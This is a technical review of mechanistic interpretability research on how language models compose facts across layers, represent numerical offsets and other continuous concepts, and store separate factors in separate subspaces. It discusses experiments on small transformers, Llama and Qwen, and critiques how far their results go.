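The problem occurs after layer 5. When asked for the capital of the country Oshawa is in, the model finds Canada in its lower layers and has to combine it with "capital" in its upper layers. But when the model learns separately that Ottawa is Canada's capital, the lower layers can already find Ottawa from the words "Canada" and "capital". The upper layers only have to turn that state into an output, so they never learn the fact. In the two-step question, the model finds Canada too late to use the lower layers, where the fact is stored. Balesni and colleagues described this problem.

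To test this account, the researchers trained a linear map to predict the last layer's state from an earlier one. From layer 5, it worked almost perfectly for single facts and noticeably less well for two-step questions, as expected if the upper layers do little for single facts. This is only a correlation, but training the upper layers further, on their own, gave stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave these layers the neglected facts as pairs of internal states, one for the entity and one for the relation. The model became much better at the two-step questions it had failed, even though it still saw no two-step examples of those facts.

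Another solution is to run the same layers twice. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the second pass could use any fact available to the first. This looped model learned to answer all four kinds of question.

Pretrained language models seem to have a similar problem. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) cites an experiment in which Biran and colleagues inserted a state from a later layer into an earlier one. This gave the model another chance to use the intermediate entity and corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, so many of the failures were not due to missing facts.

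### Identity bridges

A model can combine two facts only if the first step's output is in a form that the second step can use. A model can learn to produce "Canada" as an answer and to respond to "Canada" as an input without learning that the two are the same thing. One remedy is to add examples like "Canada → Canada" to the training data. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) call these examples identity bridges in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*.

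Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, proved that identity bridges can make the difference between complete success and guessing in a simplified transformer. It has one attention layer, followed by a linear layer that scores the answers. The training data contains three kinds of example:

1. First-step facts, such as Oshawa + country → Canada.
2. Second-step facts, such as Canada + capital → Ottawa.
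3. Identity bridges, such as Canada + same → Canada.

The test question is Oshawa + capital. The attention layer applies the same matrix V to a, the embedding of Oshawa, and b, the embedding of Canada. The theorem concerns the cosine similarity of Va and Vb. With identity bridges, this similarity approaches 1 and the model answers every question correctly. Without them, it approaches 0 and the error rate is 1 − 1/N for N possible chains, the same as for guessing. The model learns its training examples in both cases.

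This happens because training now moves both Oshawa and Canada towards the answer "Canada", so V comes to map them to nearly the same vector. When the next layer learns to turn Canada + capital into Ottawa, it therefore also turns Oshawa + capital into Ottawa. Similarly, a full GPT-2 model trained on such data answered 99.7% of the two-step questions correctly with identity bridges and none without them.

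The proof assumes that all embeddings have very many dimensions and start out perpendicular, and that the two layers learn one after the other. It also assumes that first-step facts and identity bridges appear more often than second-step facts. The result that identity bridges are necessary applies to this setting. A model trained on ordinary text may learn the same equivalence in other ways, such as by copying or restating what it has read.

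It is also debatable whether the model in the theorem composes anything. It treats Oshawa as if it were Canada, which isn't the same as finding Canada and then looking up its capital. Lin and colleagues describe their own version of the result as a shortcut. Their simplest model gives every input token a row of scores for the possible answers and adds up the rows. The following numbers are invented, but they show how it works:

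| Input token | Canada | France | Ottawa | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oshawa | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| country | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| capital | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Sum | 7 | 3 | 9 | 8 |

"Ottawa" gets the highest score without any step that produces Canada. "Capital" raises the scores of all capitals, and "Oshawa" slightly raises the score of Ottawa, which would otherwise tie with Paris. The identity bridge matters because it makes the row for "Canada" raise the scores of both Canada and Ottawa. Training tends to find a table in which similar rows share a pattern, so the row for "Oshawa", which has to raise the score of Canada, also slightly raises the score of Ottawa.

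The shortcut works less well when each subject leads to more answers. Lin and colleagues varied the number of first-step relations from one to nine. With one relation, their LLaMA-style, Qwen-style and Gemma-style models were almost perfect on new two-step questions, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations increased. GPT-2's accuracy declined along with the simplest model's, which suggests that both use a similar shortcut. Correct two-step answers also coincided with a direct association between subject and answer in fine-tuned language models.

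In the harder setting of Venuto and Venuto, identity bridges without any two-step training examples didn't work at all. The researchers instead presented each single fact a second time, with a placeholder in front that moved its relation to the position it would have as the second step of a question. They also kept two-step examples for 95% of the facts. The model then learned to answer two-step questions made from the other 5%.

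The model needed both the two-step examples and the shared format. Without the two-step examples, it failed on all new two-step questions. It also failed on the held-out facts when only those facts appeared in the new format, and it partly succeeded when all the ordinary facts but only some of the held-out ones appeared in that format. Showing a fact in the right position is therefore not enough. The model seems to learn from the two-step examples how to combine facts, and the shared format then lets it apply the same computation to facts that it has only seen singly.

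### Learning to predict every word

Most of these controlled experiments train a model to predict only the answer to each question. Language models instead learn to predict every token, which can interfere with an intermediate step. In "Ann's mother's birthplace is", a model might identify Ann's mother just after "Ann's mother's", but at that point its training rewards it for predicting "birthplace", not for representing the mother's name.

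Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, compared the two kinds of training in an invented world with two groups of 500 entities. The training data included single facts about both groups but two-step sentences about only one, and the researchers tested the models on two-step questions about the other. A standard eight-layer transformer and two existing looped designs each answered at most 1.2% of these questions correctly under either kind of training.

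The failure of the looped models is compatible with the success that Zhang and colleagues had with looping, because Zhang and Chen used only two to four two-step sentences per fact and note that a looped model can succeed with many more. Running the same layers twice makes the facts available again, but the model still has to pass on the intermediate entity in a usable form.

Zhang and Chen's own design, Baton, does this explicitly. After the first pass through the layers, it converts the model's prediction of the intermediate entity into that entity's token embedding, the same form the entity would have in an ordinary sentence. The second pass then reads this embedding. When trained to predict only the answers, two of the three Baton variants reached 98–100% accuracy on the test questions.

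Zhang and Chen trained these two variants to predict every token, and one failed completely. That variant computes the intermediate entity at the position where it must also predict the next relation. After Zhang and Chen removed that training target, its accuracy peaked at 81–98% in four runs but then fell to 1–13%. The other variant computes the intermediate entity in separate states that have no training target of their own. Its accuracy peaked at 78% on average but ended between 14% and 86%.

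During this decline, the model could still recall both facts, but it failed at the second step of the combined question. A model can learn to combine facts and then lose the ability while still improving at its training task. Someone who tested it only at the end of training could wrongly conclude that it had never learned to combine them. These models are very small, and it isn't known whether the same decline happens in large ones.

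### When the facts are in the prompt

The controlled experiments test facts stored in a model's weights, and their questions name both relations, so the experiments don't test whether a model can infer a rule from demonstrations, as it must with the Oshawa prompt. A model could infer that the answer should be a capital but be unable to use a stored fact about Canada, or it could use the facts correctly but misunderstand the demonstrations.

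When the facts are in the prompt, it no longer matters which layers store them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested this setup with models of up to 8 billion parameters, most of them trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, followed by three sentences that each give a new person the same birth year as one of the first three. For example, it could contain "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and end with "Bob was born in the year of". The model has to answer immediately.

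All the models could retrieve a birth year stated in the prompt, with at least 99.1% accuracy when there was no unrelated text. On the two-step question, almost all scored within five percentage points of the 33.3% they would get by guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, which is what a model would score if it worked out the answer a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

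The sentence about Ann is in the prompt, so facts stored in the wrong layers can't explain these failures. The model has to identify Ann early enough for a later layer to retrieve her birth year, and it apparently learns to do this slowly in ordinary pretraining. Allen-Zhu tested the models before any further training and expects larger ones to do better.

Current frontier models are much more capable, and they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Such a model might combine intermediate concepts internally or use more direct associations, and its written output would look the same either way.

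## How do models represent a numerical concept?

A model needs facts from its training text to map Oshawa to Ottawa, and its success depends partly on which layers store those facts. Solving the number puzzle "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," only requires adding 4 to the last number. Researchers can therefore train a small transformer only on such puzzles and choose which offsets it sees. The models in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* have two layers, one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 128 numbers per position.

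### Where the offset appears

Each puzzle uses one offset k and adds it to every input x, so y = x + k. The model reads four demonstrations and then a query. Numbers range from 0 to 99, and each is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The model has to learn the order from the puzzles. The offsets start at 1 and rise in steps of 3, so a model with four offsets learns 1, 4, 7 and 10. With 4, 8 or 16 offsets, the models reached almost 100% accuracy.

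Using linear probes, Hong and colleagues could first decode the offset at the second layer's attention, and the answer only in that layer's MLP. This suggests that the attention head writes the offset into the residual stream at the last position, where the query's embedding is already present, and the MLP then computes the sum of the query and the offset.

*Assign and Add* (2026) more directly checks that the MLP does the adding, using a similar small model that performs modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It also found that probes for the answer fail before the second layer's MLP and succeed after it. The researchers then ran pairs of numbers through only the part of the second attention layer that copies information, followed by the MLP, and got the right sum 99.94% of the time.

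### A line of offsets

Hong and colleagues averaged the second attention layer's output for each offset and used that average as the offset's task vector. In all three settings, more than 99.9% of the variance among these vectors lay along a single direction, and the vectors were ordered along it from the lowest offset to the highest.

Averaging alone wouldn't produce a line. If the model represented 16 offsets as vectors in unrelated directions, all equally far apart, the vectors would vary equally in 15 dimensions, and the first principal component would account for only 1/15 of the variance, or about 7%.

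The researchers next steered the model with mixtures of the first and last vectors:

mixed vector = (1 − β) × vector for the first offset + β × vector for the last offset

target offset = (1 − β) × first offset + β × last offset

With offsets 1, 4, 7 and 10 and β = 1/3, the target is (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 10) = 4. If the query is 20, the model should answer 24, whereas "add 1" would give 21 and "add 10" would give 30. Hong and colleagues scored the output against all three answers. For every β they tried, the target was in the model's top three answers almost 100% of the time, and they describe the model's first-choice accuracy as high. The top-three score is lenient, because a model that ranked 23 or 25 slightly above 24 would still pass.

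Successful steering suggests that the four vectors are roughly evenly spaced along the line, as well as in the right order. If they sat at 0, 5, 5.5 and 6, they would still be in order, but the mixture with β = 1/3 would land at 2, closer to the vector for "add 1" than to the one for "add 4".

The answer 24 is evidence of an intermediate concept, because neither "add 1" nor "add 10" produces it. The mixture could instead have made the model split its probability between 21 and 30. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) replaced the task part of a model's state with random mixtures of task vectors and found that the output followed the whole mixture, not just its largest component. The answer 24 is stronger evidence of an intermediate concept than this result, because a model can also follow a mixture by splitting its probability between the answers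 to two tasks.

Setting β to 1/3 or 2/3 produces offsets that appear in the model's training data, but setting it to 1/9 produces an offset of 2, which does not. Success with 1/9 would show that the MLP can add an offset absent from training, and not just recognise the nearest familiar one.

### Circles and rectangles

In a second task, the model reads a sequence of points on a circle around the origin and predicts the next point. The radius lies between 1 and 4, and the step size and direction of travel vary. The vectors for different radii form a smooth curve, again in order of radius. The first two principal components account for 97.1% of the variance when the model trains on 16 radii, 96.4% with 32 and 93.7% with 64.

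Hong and colleagues mixed the vectors for the smallest and largest radius, then measured how far the predicted point was from the origin. The result was closer to the target radius than to either original radius. A model can pass this test without producing the target radius exactly. For example, a radius of 3 is 20% larger than a target of 2.5, but its squared error is 0.25 against the target, compared with 4 against a radius of 1 and 1 against a radius of 4.

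The radius is also easier to infer than an offset. A single point is enough to determine it, since the radius is the point's distance from the origin, and larger circles give the network larger inputs. Even an untrained network might therefore produce vectors roughly ordered by radius, which would be worth checking. This objection doesn't apply to the offsets, because number tokens have no built-in size and the model must compare two of them to find k.

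Clockwise and counterclockwise sequences formed two separate curves when plotted together, and the first two components accounted for 89.1% of the variance. Position in this plane thus depends on the direction of travel as well as the radius.

The third task replaces the circle with a rectangle whose two side lengths vary between 1 and 4. Hong and colleagues trained a model on 32 combinations of side lengths and plotted the vectors for 64. The vectors form a smooth two-dimensional sheet, and two components account for 92.0% of the variance, so the number of main dimensions matches the number of unknown lengths. The researchers didn't steer with these vectors, so it remains unknown whether moving across the sheet would change the rectangle the model predicts.

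### When the line becomes a helix

When Hong and colleagues trained a model on 32 offsets spaced 1 apart, the vectors formed a small helix instead of a line, with odd and even offsets on separate arcs. Two components accounted for 84.5% of the variance and three for 96.1%. The model's accuracy fell to about 90%.

One possible reason is that neighbouring offsets are easy to confuse when their vectors are close together on a line. Suppose neighbouring vectors are 1 unit apart, and the model shifts the odd ones 2 units up and the even ones 2 units down. The distance between 14 and 15 grows from 1 to √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. The closest vectors are now 2 units apart, such as those for 14 and 16, so the smallest gap has doubled. Straight-line steering should then become less reliable, because the point halfway between the vectors for 1 and 3 is in the right position along the line for 2 but on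 the odd side.

The experiment changed both the number of offsets and their spacing, so it doesn't show which one bends the line. Training on 16 offsets spaced 1 apart would help separate the two effects. Training on 32 offsets spaced 3 apart would be less practical, because the largest offset would be 94, leaving it only six inputs with answers below 100.

Hong and colleagues argue that the geometry of the vectors can come only from the structure of the task, since they controlled the training. The helix complicates this claim because the shape changes with the set of offsets the model has to tell apart, even though the rule is x + k in every version.

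### The same task in Llama

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied the task in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with inputs from 1 to 100 and offsets from 1 to 30. With five demonstrations, the model was right 87% of the time.

To find the heads that carry the offset, they gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a weight between 0 and 1. They trained the weights, with a penalty for large ones, so that the weighted sum of the heads' average outputs would make the model add k without any demonstrations. Only 33 heads had a final weight above 0.2. The unweighted sum of their outputs gave 85% accuracy, compared with 31% for 33 heads chosen by their individual effects, the method Todd and colleagues use.

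Many of the 33 heads seemed to carry only general information, such as that the answer should be a number. Hu and colleagues replaced the outputs of 30 heads with averages over all offsets and kept the offset-specific outputs of the other three, one in layer 13 and two in layer 15. Accuracy was still 79%. When they instead averaged out the offset in these three heads during ordinary five-shot prompts, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to random sets of three from the other 30 heads made almost no difference. The model therefore relies on these three heads. The geography experiments did not establish this for the heads that carry countries. But the model still answers 43% of prompts correctly without the three heads' offset information, so some of that information must reach the output in another way.

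Llama represents the offsets with periodic patterns rather than arranging them in a line. In each of the three heads, six directions account for 97% of the variance among the vectors for the 30 offsets, and keeping only these directions reduces accuracy slightly, from 79% to 76%. Along suitably chosen directions, a vector's coordinate rises and falls periodically as the offset k increases. The six patterns have periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50.

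A wave of period 10 has the same value for 7, 17 and 27, so it can represent the units digit. The slower waves distinguish small offsets from large ones. The following table uses plain cosines, cos(2πk / period), to show what would happen if two offsets represented this way were averaged. The average of 1 and 11 is 6, so the last two columns would match if the offsets were represented along a straight line.

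| Period | k = 1 | k = 11 | Average of the two | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| 25 | 0.97 | −0.93 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The average has about the right size for 6 but the units digit of 1 and 11. Steering with it should therefore not make a model with this representation add 6.

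Hu and colleagues tested the role of the waves by intervening on them. When they kept only the directions with periods 2, 5 and 10 in one head, the units digit of the answer was usually right, but the whole answer was often wrong. When they removed those directions, the units digit was usually wrong, and these errors accounted for almost all the mistakes. This is causal evidence that the head carries the units digit in its own subspace.

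Removing the period-2 direction alone made little difference, even to whether the answer was odd or even. The direction may be redundant, because the two waves of period 10 can together identify the units digit, which already determines whether k is odd. The researchers suggest instead that a model can easily get parity right by chance, but this is less likely because a model that guessed would be wrong half the time.

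Llama's waves and the small model's helix both separate odd from even offsets. Llama's periods of 5 and 10 probably reflect decimal notation, which appears throughout its training text but not in the small model's training data. Results from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 also suggest that notation matters. Qwen splits numbers into single digits, whereas Llama has one token for each number below 100. Only one of Qwen's three main heads shows the waves, while the other two behave differently for offsets of 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30. Most of Qwen's mechanism remains unexplained, since even the 210 best heads give only 34% accuracy without demonstrations, compared with 91% with demonstrations.

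A model can also represent an offset better than it uses it. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 is right 64% of the time with five demonstrations. Hu and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with one head's average output, multiplied by 5, while the other important heads supplied only their general averages. Accuracy rose to 95%. Some of the gain must come from averaging over many prompts, which removes the errors of any single prompt, but the strength of the signal seems to matter too.

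### From demonstrations to an offset

Hu and colleagues gave Llama demonstrations with conflicting offsets to find out how it obtains the offset k. The attention heads took most of their information from the answer tokens, and each answer contributed its own difference, y − x. The model therefore seems to subtract x from y in each demonstration before the heads combine the results.

When the demonstrations agree, a weak signal from one demonstration tends to accompany stronger signals from others. For one head, the ten pairwise correlations among the five signals add up to −1.74 on average. If the signals vary equally, the variance of their total is 5 + 2 × (−1.74) = 1.52 times that of one signal, compared with 5 times if they were independent. The researchers call this self-correction, but the evidence is a correlation. Weakening one demonstration's signal and checking whether the later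 ones grow would test whether the signals compensate for one another.

Pretrained models can also infer an offset that applies to an intermediate result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses prompts like "4+3=8, 3+2=6", where the model has to compute the ordinary sum and then add an unstated 1. Models learn this from the examples, even though the examples contradict the addition they learned in pretraining.

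### Steering along a curve

Llama seems to use similar waves for more than plain sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), researchers trained probes to detect waves in Llama's states for problems of the form a + b. The waves appeared from around layer 15, and the same probes found similar patterns when the model answered questions about hours, months and weekdays.

If the values lie on a curve, steering should work better along the curve than straight across it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in Llama 3.1 with questions like "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" They averaged the model's states for each answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages and steered along it. The model's preferred answer moved through the intermediate values in order. Steering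 in a straight line made the answer jump between values that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any of the values.

For the concept of age, distances along the curve almost perfectly predicted how much the model's output probabilities differed (a correlation of 0.999), while straight-line distances predicted this poorly (0.36). But Wurgaft and colleagues took these states from layer 28 of 32 and grouped them by the correct answer, so the curve describes an answer the model is about to give. An unstated offset represented earlier in the network could have a different shape.

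Some continuous concepts are not numbers, such as how strongly an English verb favours the structure of "gave Mary the book" over that of "gave the book to Mary". *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) found that this preference can be read linearly from the vectors that example sentences produce in a language model, and that editing it shifts which structure the model prefers next. Surprising examples normally have a stronger effect, but injecting the vectors did not reproduce that difference.

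### What a smooth shape proves

A high share of explained variance can exaggerate how well a shape describes a model's states. The 99.9% for the small model describes only averages. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) instead measured how well a helix fits individual states in Llama 3.1 as the model counts the characters in a line. The helix explained 69% of the variance, and 73% after training on line breaks.

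A shape can also belong to a different concept from the one a researcher is looking for. In 23 × 17, multiplying the units digits gives 21, which determines both the last digit of the answer (1) and the number to carry (2). A probe for the last digit might therefore succeed by reading the 21. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, separated four questions about such concepts in three language models:

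1. Can a probe find the concept in the model's states?
2. Do the states form a recognisable shape, such as a circle or helix?
3. Does the shape belong to this concept, or does it come from a related one?
4. Does changing the shape change the output?

Kumar and colleagues ran these tests on many combinations of model, layer, concept and data preparation. Without special data preparation, probes found the concept in 89% of cases. For the third test, they removed the directions of related concepts and fitted the shapes again. Of the 1,330 cases they could test this way, 81% had a shape that seemed to come from a related concept, and only 46 passed all four tests. The third test is strict because a shape passes only if the evidence for it gets stronger after the removal, so a concept with its own shape would fail if that evidence became somewhat weaker.

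Shapes from related concepts changed the output about as often as the others, so successful steering doesn't prove that a shape represents the concept in its label.

The same question applies to the small model's line, because larger offsets go with larger answers. If the inputs are spread evenly and all answers must stay below 100, the answers in the demonstrations average 50 for an offset of 1 and 54.5 for an offset of 10. Vectors that encoded only the typical size of the answers could therefore also form an ordered line. The steering result is evidence against this explanation, because turning 20 into 24 requires something equivalent to the offset itself, which the typical size of the answers doesn't provide.

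But the small model's puzzles all belong to one family, so it has to represent little besides the query and the offset. A language model has to distinguish an offset from many other concepts, and even Llama's three heads use six dimensions each for it. Training the small model on several families together, such as addition, subtraction and multiplication, would show whether it still represents the offset along a line when it has to represent other concepts in the same 128 dimensions.

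## Are separate concepts kept in separate subspaces?

The small number-puzzle models have only one offset to represent and 128 dimensions available for it. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences that depend on five hidden variables at once, to see whether each variable gets its own subspace.

### Joint and factored representations

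Suppose a hidden process is in one of three states, and a model infers from the sequence so far that their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. Any two of these numbers determine the third, so the model needs only two dimensions to represent its estimate. For five such processes, or factors, it could store five separate estimates in perpendicular subspaces, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. Shai and colleagues call this a factored representation.

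The alternative is a joint representation, which gives a probability to every combination of states. Five factors with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Their probabilities add up to 100%, so the joint representation takes 242 dimensions. Ten such factors take 20 dimensions if represented separately and 59,048 if represented jointly.

The extra dimensions let a joint representation express correlations. Take two processes that are each equally likely to be in state A or B. If they are independent, each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. If they always match, AA and BB have 50% each. The separate estimates are the same in both cases, so a factored representation can't distinguish the cases, even though they lead to different predictions.

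Factoring loses nothing under a condition called conditional independence: once the model has seen the latest token, it can update its estimate for each factor without considering the others. To state this exactly, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix of probabilities that the whole system emits token x and moves from one hidden state to another. The condition is that this matrix splits into one matrix per factor:

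T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₃⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₄⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₅⁽ˣ⁾

The symbol ⊗ denotes the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the next. If the entry for one process's move is 0.2 and the entry for another's is 0.5, the entry for both moves together is 0.1. Shai and colleagues prove that if the estimates start out independent, they stay independent after every token, so the 10 numbers contain all the information in the 242.

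The factors can still influence one another. One process may follow different rules depending on what another has just emitted, as long as that output can be determined from the token.

The factored world hypothesis is that transformers have an inductive bias towards factored representations, meaning that training tends to find them even when a joint representation would predict better.

### Tokens with five hidden parts

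In the experiments, each of the five processes emits a sub-token at every step. Three have three hidden states and three possible sub-tokens each. The other two come from quantum physics and have no finite list of hidden states, but two numbers are still enough to estimate the state of each. They have four possible sub-tokens each. Together, the five sub-tokens determine one of 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 visible tokens.

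In one example numbering, token 347 stands for the sub-tokens 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3, and token 239 stands for 2, 1, 2, 0 and 2. The two tokens share their first four sub-tokens, but the model receives them as unrelated symbols. It has to learn the sub-tokens from the order in which tokens appear.

The main model has four layers and a residual stream of 120 dimensions, and it reads sequences of eight tokens. The joint representation needs 242 dimensions, so the main model's behaviour alone couldn't show whether a model with enough room would also use the factored form. Shai and colleagues therefore trained models with up to 480 dimensions, and these used the factored form too.

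A linear regression recovered the estimates for all five factors from the residual stream. This result doesn't distinguish between the two hypotheses, because the same regression would work on a joint representation. The probability that the first process is in state A is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations with that process in state A, and a linear regression can recover a sum.

Before training, the activations needed about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of their variance, and after training they needed 11. That is much closer to the 10 dimensions the factored representation predicts than to the 135 the joint one predicts.

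Factoring starts in the token embeddings, before the first layer. The trained embeddings vary in only about 12 directions, the number needed to represent each token's five sub-tokens separately. Three of the sub-tokens have three options and take two dimensions each, and the other two have four options and take three dimensions each, for a total of 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. So the embedding of token 347 is roughly a sum of five vectors, and it shares four of them with the embedding of token 239.

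### Are the subspaces perpendicular?

Eleven dimensions could still hold five estimates that overlap. To find the subspace of each factor, the researchers used what they call a vary-one analysis:

1. Fix the sub-tokens of four factors and generate many different sequences for the fifth.
2. Run the model on the resulting tokens and subtract the average activation, which removes the contribution of the fixed factors.
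3. Repeat this with many different choices for the fixed factors and pool the results.
4. Apply PCA. The leading directions form the subspace of the factor that varied.

After training, the five subspaces had 14 dimensions in total when measured separately and 12 when measured together, again at 95% of the variance. Shai and colleagues interpret the small difference as a sign that the subspaces are nearly perpendicular. The difference is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the dimensions of subspaces that share no direction add up at any angle. For example, two lines that cross at 45° span two dimensions, just as two perpendicular lines do.

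The researchers' other measure does take angles into account:

overlap = average of the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one subspace contains the other. The floor and a wall of a room would score 0.5, since they share one of their two directions. During training, the overlap dropped sharply for all ten pairs of factors, but only in the first two directions of each subspace. This fits the theory, which gives each factor two dimensions. Those two directions also hold most of the information about the factor's state, and the remaining directions account for little of the variance.

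The result also holds for factors that depend on one another. The researchers arranged the five processes in a chain, where each process's rules depend on the sub-tokens of those before it. The trained model used 10 dimensions. The vary-one analysis doesn't work here, because changing one factor also changes the factors after it.

None of these measurements shows that the model uses each estimate separately. A test would be to replace the two-dimensional part for one factor with its value from another sequence, then check whether only the predictions for that factor's sub-tokens change. This would be easier here than in a language model, because the correct predictions can be calculated exactly.

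Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a three-layer transformer on a similar mixture of five processes but concluded that the factors share directions. For each factor, the plot that showed it best also clearly separated the sub-tokens of at least one other factor. But the plots used the principal components of all the activations, and PCA ranks directions by variance regardless of which factor causes it. When two perpendicular factors vary by similar amounts, a principal component can point halfway between them and show both. A vary-one analysis of Levinson's model would show whether its factors overlap.

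### Factoring at the expense of prediction

Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, so that representing the factors separately would make predictions less accurate. The estimates of the five factors now depend on each other, because a genuine token is informative about all five and a random one about none, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds.

In a smaller example of the effect, two processes are each equally likely to be in state A or B. Half the time, a token shows both states, and otherwise it is chosen at random from the four possible tokens. After the token "AA", the probability that both processes are in state A is 62.5%, and each of the other three combinations has a probability of 12.5%. Each process therefore has a 75% probability of being in state A. A model that kept only these separate estimates would multiply them and get 56.25% for AA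 instead of 62.5%.

The researchers varied the share of random tokens from 0.1% to 50%. At every noise level, the model's activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed near 10 dimensions when there was little noise, but with more noise they later spread into additional dimensions, and the model's predictions improved. Even at 50% noise, the final distribution of variance was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

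That last result is hard to interpret if it comes from the 120-dimensional model, which could not have learned the full joint representation. The early collapse is more interesting because the model later learned correlations that it did not capture at first. Shai and colleagues conclude that the architecture itself favours factoring.

A simpler explanation is that the model learns the most useful information first. In these data, separate estimates give most of the possible improvement in prediction, and the correlations add a little more. The model without noise also passed through a stage with fewer than 10 dimensions before it settled at 11, as expected if it learned the largest effects first. Training on data in which the correlations matter more than the separate estimates would help distinguish the two explanations. On such data, a bias towards factoring should delay learning, whereas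 a model that learns the most useful information first should learn the correlations early.

Results from recurrent networks also suggest that the cause isn't specific to transformers. A recurrent network has no attention heads and reads one token at a time, updating a single state vector. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions needed about 10 of them to capture 95% of the variance, matching the transformer. With 64 dimensions, it needed about 16. An LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent network, needed more than 10 even with 32 dimensions. But even a recurrent network with 256 dimensions, enough for the full joint representation, stayed much closer to the factored one. The tendency to factor still seems to be strongest in transformers.

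### A concept subspace in Llama

The synthetic models learned from data with known factors. In a pretrained language model, researchers have to find the subspace themselves, as Tang and colleagues did for relations such as a country and its capital. They start from a linear model of in-context learning. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and the answer is a weighted sum of them, y = w · x. The weights differ from task to task, but only within a small subspace:

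w = Uβ

U is a fixed matrix with r perpendicular columns, where r is much smaller than d, and β is a list of r numbers that specifies the task. For example, each input might describe a house with 100 numbers, but every task in the family depends only on size and age. Then r is 2, and one task might have β = (3, −1).

A learner that knew U would have to estimate only two numbers, but ordinary regression estimates all 100 weights. Tang and colleagues prove that the prediction of ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights, splits exactly into two terms:

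prediction = (concept coordinates of x) · (estimate of β) + leakage

The concept coordinates are the parts of x that matter, here size and age. Leakage comes from chance correlations in the demonstrations. If the larger houses happen to have red doors, the regression gives some weight to door colour. When relevant and irrelevant inputs are independent in the long run, the bound on the error in β shrinks as 1/n and the bound on leakage as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Quadrupling the demonstrations therefore cuts the error bound to a quarter and the leakage bound to about half.

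The theorem is about regression, and Tang and colleagues use it only to motivate looking inside a transformer. It also requires more demonstrations than concept dimensions. Their prompts have 12 demonstrations and their subspaces in language models have at least 45 dimensions, so its bounds don't apply directly to these models.

In the patching experiments, the researchers copied different parts of the state from a run on a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt, whose demonstrations follow no single relation. They did this at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B and layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B.

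| Copied from the clean run | Llama 3: dimensions | Llama 3: accuracy | Qwen2.5: dimensions | Qwen2.5: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | 0 | 32.5% |
| Concept subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 45 | 53.0% |
| All other directions | 4,023 | 40.0% | 3,539 | 21.0% |
| Whole state | 4,096 | 65.5% | 3,584 | 57.0% |
| Clean prompt, for comparison | – | 66.0% | – | 57.0% |

In Llama, fewer than 2% of the dimensions recover 78.8% of the lost accuracy, and the rest recover none of it.

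The researchers also swapped relations for items that have two, such as a country's capital and its official language. They copied the state from a run on one relation into a run on the other. Copying Llama's whole state made the model answer according to the new relation in 76% of cases in one direction and 64% in the other, about as often as ordinary demonstrations of that relation do. In a control experiment, copying only the learned subspace worked in 58.8% of cases. Copying a random subspace of the same size worked in 2.3%, and copying a subspace from an unrelated task worked in 3.3%, about the same as the 2.5% without any intervention.

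Directions outside the concept subspace seem to affect accuracy more than the table suggests. Tang and colleagues measured how demonstrations change Llama's state, then added parts of that change to a run without demonstrations. Adding the part outside the subspace gave 39% accuracy when the change came from one demonstration and 58% when it came from twelve. Adding the part inside gave 51% and about 66%, while the demonstrations themselves gave 55% and 75%. These results may differ from the table's because the corrupted prompts used there, which have shuffled answers, still show the format and the kind of answer. If the other directions carry that information, copying them into a corrupted run adds nothing new.

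### Does the subspace carry the relation or the answer?

Because the clean and corrupted prompts share a query, the patch might restore accuracy by copying the finished answer. The swaps have the same weakness. If the query is France and the copied state changes the model's answer from "Paris" to "French", the state may encode the concept "official language" or only the answer "French".

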